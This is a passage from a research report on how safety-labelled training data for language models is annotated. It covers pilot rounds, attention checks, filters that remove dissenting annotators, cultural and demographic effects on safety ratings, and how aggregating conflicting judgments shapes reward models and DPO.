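where each c is 0 or 1, b is a constant, and no weight w can be negative. Suppose b is −3 and "ammunition" and "assembly instructions" each have a weight of 2 (invented figures). A text that mentions only ammunition then has a 27 per cent chance of an "unsafe" label, and a text with both has a 73 per cent chance. The other version is a list of rules such as "ammunition AND assembly instructions", any one of which is enough to make a text unsafe.

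Both versions treat a text as safe by default, so no concept can make it safer. For the quoted slur, a concept like "educational explanation" could not offset "slur". The vocabulary would need separate concepts for a slur used as an insult and a slur quoted in a lesson.

The researchers tested accuracy mainly by using language models in place of human annotators. Five models from the GPT-4o and Qwen families labelled answers from the drugs-and-weapons part of BeaverTails and from WildGuardMix, another public safety dataset. On BeaverTails, any two models disagreed on 10 to 20 per cent of the answers. On answers not used for fitting, the logistic APMs correctly predicted a model's labels 73 to 82 per cent of the time for BeaverTails and 74 to 79 per cent for WildGuardMix. The rule lists had similar accuracy but identified only 47 to 78 per cent of the answers that the model had marked unsafe.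 The researchers report accuracy above 80 per cent in the paper's summary, but this is true for only some of the models. The APMs predicted the original BeaverTails labels more accurately, at about 90 per cent, perhaps because those labels are more consistent than any single model's.

In a separate test, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. The APM for the first run relied on drug concepts and the APM for the second relied on weapon concepts, which correctly reflected the difference in instructions.

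They also checked whether an APM identifies the real reasons for a label. For each text that a model had marked unsafe, GPT-4o made small edits to remove or alter the concepts that the APM had identified as the reasons, and the original model labelled the text again. If the APM was right, the label should have changed to "safe". The APM's prediction matched the new label for most of the edited texts. This is encouraging, but the test is lenient, because replacing a dangerous item with a harmless one would change almost anyone's verdict, whatever rule they were following. The edits also varied, and sometimes GPT-4o only added a disclaimer.

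The researchers then studied human annotators using DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 annotators each rated for safety. They drew up a new concept list that included actions, such as the chatbot asking a follow-up question, and compared each annotator's rules with rules fitted to experts' labels. Some annotators made the same mistake as Anna and had a rule against harmful behaviour by the user, although their task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had marked such replies safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them, so the researchers classed these cases as ambiguity.

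They also fitted rules to the majority label within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot answered kindly, then asked about Mount Everest. Millennials judged this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. Most groups had rules that flagged conversations the overall majority called safe.

Oesterling and colleagues sorted these findings into the three causes themselves. They acknowledge that an APM shows what two annotators disagree about but not why. An annotator who dislikes follow-up questions, for example, may have read the policy differently or may hold different values. The method seems most useful for choosing a few conversations to discuss with annotators. The researchers have not yet tested whether rewriting a policy on this basis improves agreement.

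### Pilots, checks and timing

A pilot round is a simpler way to catch misunderstandings and vague rules before most of the labelling is done. For their AIMS dataset, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (*Paved with True Intents*, 2026) had six university students label the same 30 prompts, then finalised the guidelines. The students went on to label about 320 prompts each, writing a sentence on what the user wanted and rating the harm on a four-point scale. The researchers had deliberately chosen hard prompts, which a group of classifiers had given a 35 to 65 per cent chance of being harmful. When the researchers reduced the scale to safe and harmful, kappa was 0.55.

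The students' labels differed from WildGuardMix's original ones for 27.5 per cent of the prompts. To see which labels were better for training, the researchers trained the same safety classifier on each set and changed nothing else. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts it catches with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, was 0.800 with the original labels and 0.811 with the students'. It reached 0.822 when the training data also included the sentences about intent. The gain is small and comes from one comparison, but the dataset's 1,724 annotations would take only about 27 hours at the median pace of 57 seconds each.

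*Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that about half reported no clear quality assurance. Twenty-four projects held meetings to discuss the labels, and only ten of those reported refining the guidelines as a result.

Once the main work starts, developers usually mix in two kinds of test. An attention check states which label to choose, so it only shows whether annotators are reading. A known-answer item looks like ordinary work but has an agreed label, so it also tests whether they understand the policy. For *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of how models judge their own answers, a more experienced team labelled 210 items. The regular in-house annotators averaged 91 per cent accuracy on these items, with at least 84 per cent on every quality they rated. When someone repeatedly failed attention checks, other annotators redid their work.

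Known-answer items work well with prescriptive instructions. With descriptive instructions, they are fair only where nobody would seriously disagree about the answer. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) chose its items on that principle and put two in each batch of 40 questions, along with two repeated questions and an attention check. It dropped every batch with two or more wrong answers, which removed 12 per cent of the data.

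Failure rates depend heavily on who does the work. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) hired experienced fact-checkers through the recruitment platform Prolific and excluded only 4 of 424 for failing attention checks. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of what the word "they" refers to, discarded the work of 23 of its 41 crowdsourced annotators. Because the researchers still had to pay all 41, the price of 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33. This made the crowdsourced examples more expensive than those from local students, whose price of $68.75 had initially seemed high.

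A lenient check can also let careless people through. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) placed three attention checks among every 30 posts and excluded annotators who failed two. If there are two labels to choose from, someone clicking at random passes this kind of test half the time. Fast answers are another common warning sign, but not a reliable one by themselves. A quarter of the annotations AIMS kept took 34 seconds or less.

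When training annotators for Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues made 9.4 per cent of the tasks attention tests, and let a group move on only when at least 85 per cent of its written feedback was of medium or high quality. They removed more than 350 people for failing multiple checks, compared with about ten times as many who contributed to the finished dataset.

### Filters that remove dissent

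Some projects also remove annotators whose labels look unusual. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) tested candidates on German TikTok comments about immigration. One candidate passed the attention checks but was excluded because their average kappa with the others was only 0.13 on whether a comment portrayed immigrants negatively. This person may have misunderstood the question or had a different threshold for what counts as negative.

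Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, measured how often filters of this kind pick the wrong people. They used two datasets whose creators had already identified careless annotators from several kinds of evidence. These were 19 of the 123 annotators in DICES and 40 of the 207 in an opinion survey of Mechanical Turk workers. They then tried three filters that use only the labels. The first scores each person by their average kappa with everyone else. The second, CrowdTruth, also rewards agreement but allows for ambiguous items. The third, MACE, estimates how likely each person is to give the true answer instead of following a personal habit. The researchers removed increasing numbers of the lowest-scoring annotators and checked whether they were the ones already identified as careless.

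On DICES, kappa and MACE were more accurate than removing nobody only when they removed fewer than 10 per cent of annotators, and they were most accurate at 2 to 4 per cent. On the survey, no filter was more accurate than removing nobody. All the filters moved the average label away from that of the honest annotators once they removed more than about 5 per cent of annotators. In most cases, they also reduced the variety of opinion in the data, and CrowdTruth reduced it most.

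The filters fail because they are designed to detect random behaviour. Most of the careless annotators labelled much like everyone else, and the ones who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. Suppose the majority marks 10 of 100 answers unsafe. An annotator who always clicks "safe" agrees with the majority on 90. A careful annotator who flags those 10 and another 20 agrees on only 80, so a filter based on raw agreement would remove the careful one first. Kappa should do better, since it gives the annotator who always clicks "safe" a score of 0 and the careful one 0.41. But when Fleisig and colleagues added simulated annotators who always gave the most common answer, the kappa filter missed them too.

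Keeping every annotator also causes problems. In simulations for *NUTMEG* (2025), a method for separating careless labels from real differences between groups, estimates of a minority's opinion became less accurate as the share of careless annotators grew. Small groups are also easy to miss. If a group makes up 10 per cent of the annotators and three people chosen at random label each item, 73 per cent of items have no label from that group (0.9³). With 15 people per item, the figure is still 21 per cent. A filter that removes a few honest members of the group raises these percentages.

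Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding other evidence, such as timing and test questions with clear answers. For the DIVE dataset of image safety ratings, described in *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), the researchers used automatic flags only to decide whose work to inspect. A reviewer then read the work and could keep an annotator's data because of a thoughtful comment. One rule flagged anyone who chose "Not harmful" more than 35 times. Manual review was necessary because this rule catches people who sincerely find few images harmful as well as people who click without looking. How much dissent to tolerate depends on the instructions. Someone who keeps ignoring a clear policy is a problem for prescriptive data, but removing the same person from a descriptive dataset biases the sample of opinions.

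### Answers that annotators get from a model

Annotators can now use a language model to write their responses, and passing an attention check does not show that they wrote the text themselves. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*. Of the 100 who had collected free text through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed machine-written submissions. The share was 60 per cent among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that newer researchers miss some cases. These are shares of researchers, not of submissions. The paper also cites earlier estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of annotators used language models for writing tasks, and that 34 per cent of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions.

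Researchers who noticed annotators using a model relied mostly on the style and speed of the answers, each mentioned by 64 per cent. Only five used detection software, which becomes much less accurate when someone paraphrases the text. About a fifth had annotators who volunteered that they had used a model. While 57 per cent excluded the affected answers, 14 per cent included at least some without treating them differently.

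When annotators use a language model to do their work, the harm to safety data depends on the task. If they submit a model's text as a demonstration, SFT teaches the new model to imitate the one that wrote it, including its values, even though the dataset is described as human-written. Model use is harder to detect in preference comparisons, because a choice has no writing style to check. A developer who uses diverse candidate responses to capture views outside a model's usual opinions would gain little if annotators let another model choose between them.

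So far, efforts to stop annotators from using AI have mostly made it harder to do so. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* banned AI use, blocked known browser agents and flagged people who selected or copied text. Zhang and colleagues removed annotators they suspected of having a model write their explanations. Surveyed researchers who took precautions most often used warnings, but nobody knows how well warnings work.

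Developers can also allow annotators some help from a model and control when they see it. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about what AI agents should keep private, annotators first labelled two long answers, chose one and explained why. They then saw a model's comparison of the two and could revise their work. This order lets annotators correct oversights without the model shaping their first judgment, although their revisions may still lean towards the model's opinion.

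### Pay and disturbing material

PrivacyAlign paid its 599 annotators £10 an hour and limited each to six items. Unlike a fixed price per item, an hourly rate doesn't reward rushing. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of how people correct a model's suggestions, warns against assuming that performance-based pay, such as bonuses for accuracy, produces better data. No incentive helps if the task is beyond the annotator's ability. In safety work, a bonus for matching the expected label would also encourage annotators to guess what the majority thinks.

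Much safety data is unpleasant. In the comments that Wang and colleagues analysed, fear was the emotion annotators mentioned most often, at 233 times. Nearly half of those mentions concerned violent images, but images that annotators had rated as not harmful came second. Annotators described content as distressing, and some mentioned anxiety and mental health. The comments show that the official harm label is a poor guide to which items will upset annotators. They record only reactions at the time, so they can't show whether the work does lasting harm.

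One way to protect annotators is to let them skip items. The students who labelled AIMS could mark any prompt for removal, including one they did not want to label. Ferrao and colleagues removed 11.4 per cent of all annotations, mostly because of this mark. The mark also covered nonsensical and repeated prompts, so we can't tell from the figure how many prompts the students found upsetting. A separate button for distress would record this. It would also help with a side effect of skipping. If sensitive annotators avoid the worst material, its labels come mainly from the people it bothers least.

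## Recruiting annotators: which differences between people change the ratings

A dataset will lack some judgments if the developer never hires people with a particular outlook, even if the annotators skip nothing. Recruiting a varied group takes longer and costs more, so a developer needs to know which differences between people change their safety ratings, and by how much.

### Two ways to collect the evidence

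DICES-990, the larger part of the DICES dataset, contains 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues recruited 173 annotators, 93 in India and 80 in the United States, and removed 13 for poor work (*DICES Dataset*). Each conversation has 60 to 70 ratings, while most annotation projects collect three to five. Annotators answered detailed questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" marked the conversation as unsafe. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of eight datasets, used ratings from 119 of these annotators, about 52 ratings per conversation.

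With this many ratings of the same text, researchers can compare groups directly. If 30 per cent of Indian annotators and 10 per cent of American annotators called the same reply unsafe (invented figures), the text couldn't explain the gap. But DICES-990 covers only two countries, and any difference in how the project recruited or managed the two groups would look like a cultural difference.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries. Each person filled in a survey about their background and values, then held about six conversations with language models: two on any topic, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered each opening message. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded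 a score from 1 to 100 without showing it, and then continued the conversation with their favourite model. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored answers, all from late 2023. Its samples from the United States and the United Kingdom, each with a quota of at least 300 people, roughly match the census for age, gender and ethnicity.

Because participants wrote their own prompts, PRISM can show what different people want to talk about, but hardly any two people scored the same text. If Kenyans gave a model lower scores than Italians did, they might have asked it harder questions. Everyone also spoke English and worked through Prolific, and the sample as a whole is disproportionately white, Western and educated.

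### Who raises which topics, and who picks the winner

Kirk and colleagues used software to group 70 per cent of the opening prompts into 22 topics, then tested whether people's backgrounds predicted which topics they raised. After accounting for the type of conversation, they found that 11 per cent of the links they tested between a characteristic and a topic were significant at the 1 per cent level, compared with about 1 per cent expected by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men. Older people talked more about elections and travel, and Black participants talked less about climate change than white participants. Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

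These differences are real but modest. When the researchers looked at small groups of closely related prompts, 84 per cent of the groups were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw would be. The instruction also had a large effect on topics, since people asked to discuss something controversial turned to abortion or the Israel–Palestine conflict, while people with a free choice turned to recipes and travel. A developer who wants prompts on a neglected topic may get them faster by asking for them than by changing whom it recruits. However, people's preferences between answers varied even within groups of matching prompts, such as one in which seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists.

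Kirk and colleagues also used the scores to rank the 21 models separately for each region. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of this movement is probably noise, because when the researchers repeatedly drew 100 people from the whole dataset, support was spread fairly evenly over the top ten models. The models are long out of date, so their rankings are only of historical interest, but the effect of sampling on rankings is still relevant.

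To measure that effect, the researchers simulated a small group choosing one model for everybody. They drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from the American sample, picked the model with the highest average score in that group, and checked how the population had rated it. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a worse model. Groups of 100 men picked worse models for the population than groups of 100 people drawn from the full sample. Groups of 100 white participants appeared to pick slightly better models for the population on average, but non-white participants were worse off. The average didn't show this loss, presumably because most of the sample is white.

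Even the most popular model would not have been most people's first choice. If an American participant had seen its answer beside those of three randomly chosen models, they would have picked it 45 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. These scores are for general quality, and people can enjoy an answer they would consider unsafe, so safety ratings need separate evidence.

### Separating culture from age, gender and ethnicity

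If annotators in one country rate chatbot replies more harshly than those in another, the cause could be culture, or the first group might be older or include more women. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need datasets that record both where annotators come from and their demographics. Saakyan and colleagues followed citations from well-known safety datasets and searched the papers of major conferences, and found 1,062 candidate records. Only eight datasets recorded both. Two of them, DICES-990 and the image dataset DIVE, were partly their own work.

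Few of the datasets report annotators' cultural values, so the researchers inferred them from each annotator's country. They used Inglehart and Welzel's two value dimensions and the cultural zones on their map. A zone is a group of countries with similar values and a related history or religion. It can include countries from different parts of the world; the Philippines, for example, is in the "Latin America" zone.

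Comparing agreement within each group is a common way to look for differences, but the result can depend on the statistic. In DICES-350, the smaller part of DICES, Latine annotators agreed with one another most by a measure of inter-annotator reliability. White annotators agreed most by the share who chose the most popular answer. Saakyan and colleagues used multilevel models instead. These models estimate several sources of variation at once, and they don't need a large sample in every combination of age, gender, ethnicity and country. For ratings on a scale, the model is

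rating = β₀ + (effect of demographics) + (effect of zone) + uᵢ + vⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here β₀ is the starting level. The term uᵢ is annotator i's personal harshness, or how far their ratings tend to fall above or below those of other people with the same demographics and zone. The term vⱼ is how harmful item j seems to people in general, and εᵢⱼ is whatever remains in that one rating. For yes-or-no labels, the same kind of sum predicts the odds of "unsafe".

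The model treats the u values as draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's variance. If the variance shrinks when the researchers add zone to the formula, part of what had looked like personal harshness was a difference between zones. The researchers also tested whether the extra terms improved the model's fit by more than chance would, and corrected for running the test on eight datasets. The table shows the percentage by which the variance between annotators falls when they add demographics to the model, and then when they add zone as well. "n.s." means the improvement in fit was not statistically significant.

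| Dataset | What annotators judged | Annotators | Cut from demographics | Further cut from zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | Safety of AI-generated images | 636 | 8.9 | none (n.s.) |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 379 | 4.4 (n.s.) | 18.5 |
| PRISM | Safety of chatbot answers | 1,303 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot replies | 119 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | 10.5 (n.s.) | 2.1 (n.s.) |
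| D3 | Offensiveness of texts | 4,309 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| CREHate | Toxicity of texts | 1,039 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| Severity | How upsetting harmful topics are | 1,416 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

Adding zone to demographics improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets. In NLPositionality, 97 per cent of annotators came from one zone, so there was little to compare. In DIVE, zone predicted ratings by itself but added nothing once demographics were in the model. All of DIVE's annotators lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, where ethnicity probably conveys much of the same information as country of birth.

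The effect is consistent but small. Accounting for zone reduced the variance between annotators by an average of 4.6 per cent, or 2.7 per cent without CulturalFrames. CulturalFrames is the only dataset in which people from each culture judged their own set of images, so its large figure may partly reflect differences between the images.

D3, which has annotators in 21 countries, gives an example of such a small effect. Its average score is about 1, where 0 means not offensive at all. Compared with annotators in the English-speaking zone, those in the African-Islamic zone scored texts 0.30 higher, and those in the Confucian zone, which is mostly East Asian, scored them 0.19 lower. Within a zone, annotators' personal harshness had a standard deviation of about 0.64. The African-Islamic and Confucian zones are the furthest apart, and a randomly chosen annotator from the first would be harsher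 than one from the second about 71% of the time. This is a clear tendency, but a person's zone is still a poor guide to how they will rate.

D3 also shows that differences between demographic groups can vary by zone. Women scored texts 0.26 higher than men did in the English-speaking zone but 0.28 lower in the Confucian zone, and the gap almost vanishes when averaged over all zones. Saakyan and colleagues found this kind of interaction between zone and demographics only in D3, but it may have been undetectable in the other datasets, which have fewer ratings and didn't balance age and gender within each zone.

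### Finding the items that only one group objects to

The zone term in the formula is the same for every item, so it measures only whether a group is harsher in general. Two groups can be equally harsh overall but object to different things. To find such cases, Saakyan and colleagues also tested individual items, sorting annotators into the four cultural quadrants and looking for items that a majority of exactly one quadrant would consider unsafe.

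One example is an angry comment in D3 asking how many more decades the Catholic Church will need to "wise up". None of the 8 annotators from secular, self-expression countries rated it harmful, while all 5 from traditional, self-expression countries did. The threshold for "harmful" is low, since any score above 0 counts.

Thirteen people can't settle what two large populations think, so the test works with probabilities. It starts by assuming that the share of a quadrant who would object is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, then updates this with the votes. Write H for the resulting probability that a majority of the quadrant would object. When all n annotators object, H equals 1 − 0.5ⁿ⁺¹, and when none do, it equals 0.5ⁿ⁺¹. For the comment about the Church:

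H(traditional, self-expression) = 1 − 0.5⁶ = 0.984

H(secular, self-expression) = 0.5⁹ = 0.002

The probability that a majority objects only in the traditional group is 0.984 × (1 − 0.002), or about 0.98. The split is less certain for a CREHate post that supports Uganda's campaign against homosexuality. Of the annotators from secular, self-expression countries, 11 of 15 called it harmful, compared with 1 of 5 from secular, survival countries. Those counts give a probability of about 0.86 that a majority objects only in the self-expression group.

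An item counts as culturally sensitive if this probability is above 0.5 for exactly one quadrant. Each quadrant needs at least three ratings, and its annotators can't all be of the same gender or age group (or ethnicity, where the researchers could apply that rule). In DIVE, DICES-990, D3 and CREHate, between 11 and 14 per cent of items qualified. In Severity, 3 per cent did, or 2 of 66. NLPositionality had only nine usable items, and the researchers couldn't run the test on CulturalFrames or PRISM because of how those datasets were designed. The average rate over the six datasets was about 10 per cent. It dropped to about 3 per cent when the researchers raised the threshold to 0.7, and to 0.4 per cent at 0.9.

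The lower threshold lets in many chance results. If two quadrants held identical views on an item, every annotator in both might be equally likely to call it harmful or not. With three annotators in each quadrant, such an item would qualify 22 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent at the 0.7 threshold. Most items divide people less evenly than this, so chance may not explain the whole 10 per cent, but some of the items probably divide people within every quadrant. Shuffling the quadrant labels among annotators and rerunning the test would show how many. The definition also excludes items that two quadrants consider unsafe and two consider safe, which matter to a developer too.

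Saakyan and colleagues calculated the 10 per cent from all the items they could test, although in places they describe it as the share of unsafe items that a narrow group of annotators would miss. No single missing quadrant accounts for it. In D3, leaving out the traditional, survival countries would hide 289 of 4,453 items, or 6.5 per cent, while leaving out the secular, survival countries would hide only 12. Across DIVE, DICES-990 and D3, about two thirds of the sensitive items drew objections only from the traditional, survival quadrant and about a quarter only from the secular, self-expression quadrant, so recruiting entirely outside the West would create gaps too.

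Hiring people from the missing quadrant doesn't guarantee that their objections will affect the model. In the Church example, 5 of 13 annotators objected, so a majority vote would record the comment as safe. Treating every objection as decisive would also be a mistake. Saakyan and colleagues warn that it could lead to over-refusal and censorship.

### Do group labels matter if individuals differ more?

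The main objection to recruiting by group is that group membership explains little of the difference between individuals. Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge that in earlier research, including the original study of D3, an annotator's own moral values or rating habits predicted their labels better than demographics did. In their own results, demographics and zone together leave between 78 and 96 per cent of the variance between annotators unexplained, depending on the dataset. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the variation in people's choices on everyday prompts was within countries.

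This is a good argument against using group labels to guess one person's views. It is a weaker argument against using them to recruit, because averaging over many annotators largely cancels out personal differences but doesn't make up for leaving out a whole population. In D3, the average harshness of 100 randomly chosen annotators from one zone would typically be within about 0.06 of the true average for that zone. Recruiting 10,000 annotators from the English-speaking zone would measure that zone's average more precisely, but they would still score texts about 0.30 lower than annotators from the African-Islamic zone.

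Recruiting directly for a spread of values would be better, if a developer could afford it. PRISM's survey asked people to describe their core beliefs and rate how much they cared about features such as factual accuracy and creativity. The whole task, including the conversations, took 70 minutes on average at £9 an hour, or about £10.50 a person. That is affordable for 1,500 people, but developers would have to survey many more people than they hire if the values they want are rare on the platform. A cheaper compromise is to recruit by country and demographics, then ask a few questions about values. Developers could also use the answers to check whether the people recruited are typical of their countries, since English-speaking Prolific workers in a traditional society may not be very traditional.

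### Can a model stand in for missing people?

A developer who can't find annotators in a quadrant might ask a language model to judge items as those annotators would. Saakyan and colleagues tested this on 7,119 items from DICES-990, CREHate and D3. For each item, a model predicted whether a majority of annotators in each available quadrant would call it unsafe. They fine-tuned two open models, DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B, on part of the human data. They also gave two commercial models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, descriptions of the four quadrants and asked them to answer as annotators from each.

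All four models did better on DICES-990 and CREHate than a rule that always answers "unsafe". The rule was easy to beat on DICES-990 because few items there are unsafe, and its F1 score was about 0.22 for the American quadrant and 0.37 for the Indian one. On D3, the only one of the three datasets with all four quadrants, the models did not consistently beat the rule. Every model did about as well as the rule or worse for the secular/survival and traditional/self-expression quadrants. These two quadrants also have the fewest annotators across the eight datasets, so they are where developers would most want a substitute for human annotators. Larger models might do better, since the team tested only small ones and ran the commercial models on low reasoning effort.

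Replacing annotators with models also makes it easy to mistake consistency for accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) had three models rate prompts for safety, each paired with a description of a person, such as a young, urban, college-educated Asian woman. They report that the ratings were highly reliable (0.87, where 1 is perfect) and changed little with the demographic description, and conclude that such evaluation can be "scalable and demographically robust". But a model that ignored the description would also give reliable ratings that changed little with it. To show that a model represents young Asian women, researchers would have to compare its ratings with ratings from young Asian women.

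Models may be more useful for finding the items that need more human opinions. Saakyan and colleagues trained the two open models to distinguish all 485 culturally sensitive items in D3 from 485 D3 items that every quadrant considered safe. Gemma reached an F1 score of 0.72 and DeBERTa 0.71. Calling every item sensitive would score 0.67, so the improvement is small, and only Gemma's was statistically significant. Both models scored about 15 per cent lower on this task than on separating items everyone considered safe from items everyone considered unsafe.

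Even a weak filter can save money. An F1 score of 0.72 on this test is consistent with a filter that finds 75 per cent of sensitive items and wrongly flags 33 per cent of safe ones. Among 1,000 items, 100 of them sensitive, such a filter would flag 372, including 75 of the sensitive ones, while choosing 372 items at random would find about 37. However, filters trained on D3 did not work on DICES-990 or CREHate, so a developer would first need ratings from all the relevant quadrants on a sample of its own data.

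### Whom to recruit and what to record

Saakyan and colleagues recommend recruiting by cultural quadrant as well as by age, gender and ethnicity. None of the eight datasets was built using all of these criteria. Quadrants are convenient because there are only four, but they group very different countries together, such as those in the Confucian and Orthodox European zones. When the researchers replaced zones with quadrants, the improvement over demographics was significant in five datasets instead of six, and variance between annotators fell by an average of 2.7 per cent instead of 4.6. A developer could set a minimum number of annotators for each quadrant, then recruit them from several zones and countries within it.

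The demographic mix should be similar in every quadrant. If the annotators from one quadrant are mostly young men and those from another mostly older women, nobody can separate the effect of culture from those of age and gender afterwards. Not every combination of quadrant, age, gender and ethnicity needs annotators, because multilevel models can handle some empty combinations. Even simpler targets are hard to meet. For DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues wanted equal numbers of US annotators in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity, but after quality checks they had 49 from the youngest generation and 27 from the oldest. Kirk and colleagues had to run 33 separate national studies because Prolific's workers outside the United States and the United Kingdom were mostly in Europe and North America.

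People from different quadrants also need to rate at least a shared set of items. Three ratings from each of four quadrants make 12 per item, about three or four times the usual number. For a large training set, it would be more realistic to collect all 12 only for a random sample and for items that seem sensitive because a filter flagged them or early raters disagreed. The random sample is needed to find sensitive items that the filter misses.

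For each annotator, a developer should record age, gender, ethnicity, education, country of birth and the country where they have lived longest. Current residence is a weaker substitute, because someone may have moved there recently. In PRISM, zones assigned by country of birth predicted safety scores better than zones assigned by residence. People with two nationalities may report the one that gets them more work, and in DIVE, birthplace predicted ratings but nationality did not. Each rating also needs codes identifying the annotator and the item, because a multilevel model can't estimate how harshly each person rates without them. NLPositionality recorded only session codes, so one person could appear as several.

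Publishing details about annotators makes them easier to identify. The 104 people whose ratings remained in DICES-350 fall into five ethnic groups, three age groups and two genders, which gives 30 combinations with an average of three or four people in each. Adding birthplace and country of longest residence would single out many of them. The ratings can be sensitive too, because they may reveal what someone thinks about religion or homosexuality in a country where that opinion is dangerous. PRISM also contains people's own conversations on such subjects. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with codes, checked the text for personal details and banned users of the data from trying to identify anyone, but they say that privacy risks remain.

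DICES sets a reasonable minimum standard for collecting demographics. Annotators signed a consent form that described the data collection, gave their demographics only after finishing the ratings, could choose "Prefer not to answer" for every question, and could leave at any time. Asking at the end also prevents the questions from influencing the ratings. A developer can further reduce the privacy risk by publishing a broader category instead of the exact country. The category shouldn't be too broad, though, because in PRISM an annotator's zone helped predict safety scores even after accounting for demographics, but their broader quadrant did not.

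## Combining the judgments of annotators who disagree

A developer that recruits annotators with different outlooks has to turn their conflicting judgments into training data for one model. The method for doing this, called aggregation, affects which judgments the model learns and how strongly it learns them.

Suppose two groups of annotators compare a refusal with a direct answer to the same prompt. Group A makes up 60 per cent of the annotators, and 90 per cent of its members prefer the refusal. Group B makes up the other 40 per cent, and only 20 per cent of its members prefer the refusal. The share of all annotators who prefer it is

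0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

In the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a score gap of about 0.49 in favour of the refusal. The gap would be 2.20 for group A alone and −1.39 for group B, which favours the direct answer. A reward model trained on the pooled judgments learns a mild preference for refusing, which fits neither group. With β at 0.1, DPO can multiply the odds of refusing by about 130, even for users from group B, most of whom want the direct answer.

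The result also depends on the mix of annotators recruited. If group A makes up less than 43 per cent of them, the pooled preference switches to the direct answer, even though no individual annotator's preference has changed.

### What each rule passes on to training

If the developer keeps every rating from 100 annotators, 62 training pairs favour the refusal and 38 favour the direct answer, and the reward gap between the two responses settles at 0.49. The model learns the size of the split but not which annotators are on each side.

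A majority vote reduces the 100 judgments to one pair, with the refusal chosen, and nothing in that pair stops the gap from widening. In practice, a developer has a few annotators on each of many similar prompts, so some majorities favour the other response by chance. With five randomly drawn annotators per prompt, the refusal wins 72 per cent of the majority votes, which gives a gap of 0.93. With 25 annotators, it wins 89 per cent, and the gap is 2.1, nearly the same as for group A alone. If the developer takes a majority vote, hiring more annotators therefore makes group B's opinion less visible in the data.

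Requiring all annotators to agree seems more cautious, but it also exaggerates the majority view. When three annotators judge each prompt, they all agree on only 29 per cent of prompts like this one, and on 81 per cent of those they all choose the refusal.

Averaging can mean two things. If the developer averages choices, the refusal gets a label of 0.62, and the loss for a gap g is

loss = −0.62 log σ(g) − 0.38 log σ(−g)

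This is lowest at the same gap of 0.49, so nothing is lost compared with keeping every rating. If the developer averages scores, how strongly annotators feel also counts. Suppose group A, with 60 per cent of the annotators, gives the refusal 4 out of 5 and the direct answer 3, while group B gives them 1 and 5. The refusal averages 2.8 and the direct answer 3.8, so the direct answer wins even though most annotators scored it lower. Averaging is fair only if a point on the scale means the same to both groups.

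Developers should store the individual ratings, whichever rule they use to combine them. They can later compute any of these summaries from the ratings, but they can't recover a 62 to 38 split from a majority label.

### Testing the rules on real ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), published at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, Ali, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same ratings combined in different ways. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on a five-point scale. This gave 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each quality. About three annotators rated each of the 1,761 answers, and they all gave the same rating only about 15 per cent of the time.

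The prompts came from red-teaming and bias datasets and from BeaverTails, filtered for words related to gender. Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, a small model without safety filtering, wrote all the answers, some of them under instructions to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. The researchers then fine-tuned seven uncensored models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored their answers for toxicity, from 0 to 1, and marked whether each one showed emotional awareness. The figures below combine all seven models, and a toxicity change of −0.242 means that the score fell by 0.242 after fine-tuning.

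The groups rated answers differently, but the percentages that Ali and colleagues report can make the differences look larger than they are. Their figure for men rating answers "18% less toxic" than women did is a difference in odds, so if half the women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45 per cent of men would. Black participants had 44 per cent higher odds than white participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and conservatives had 27 per cent higher odds than liberals. People also disagreed a lot within each group, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity.

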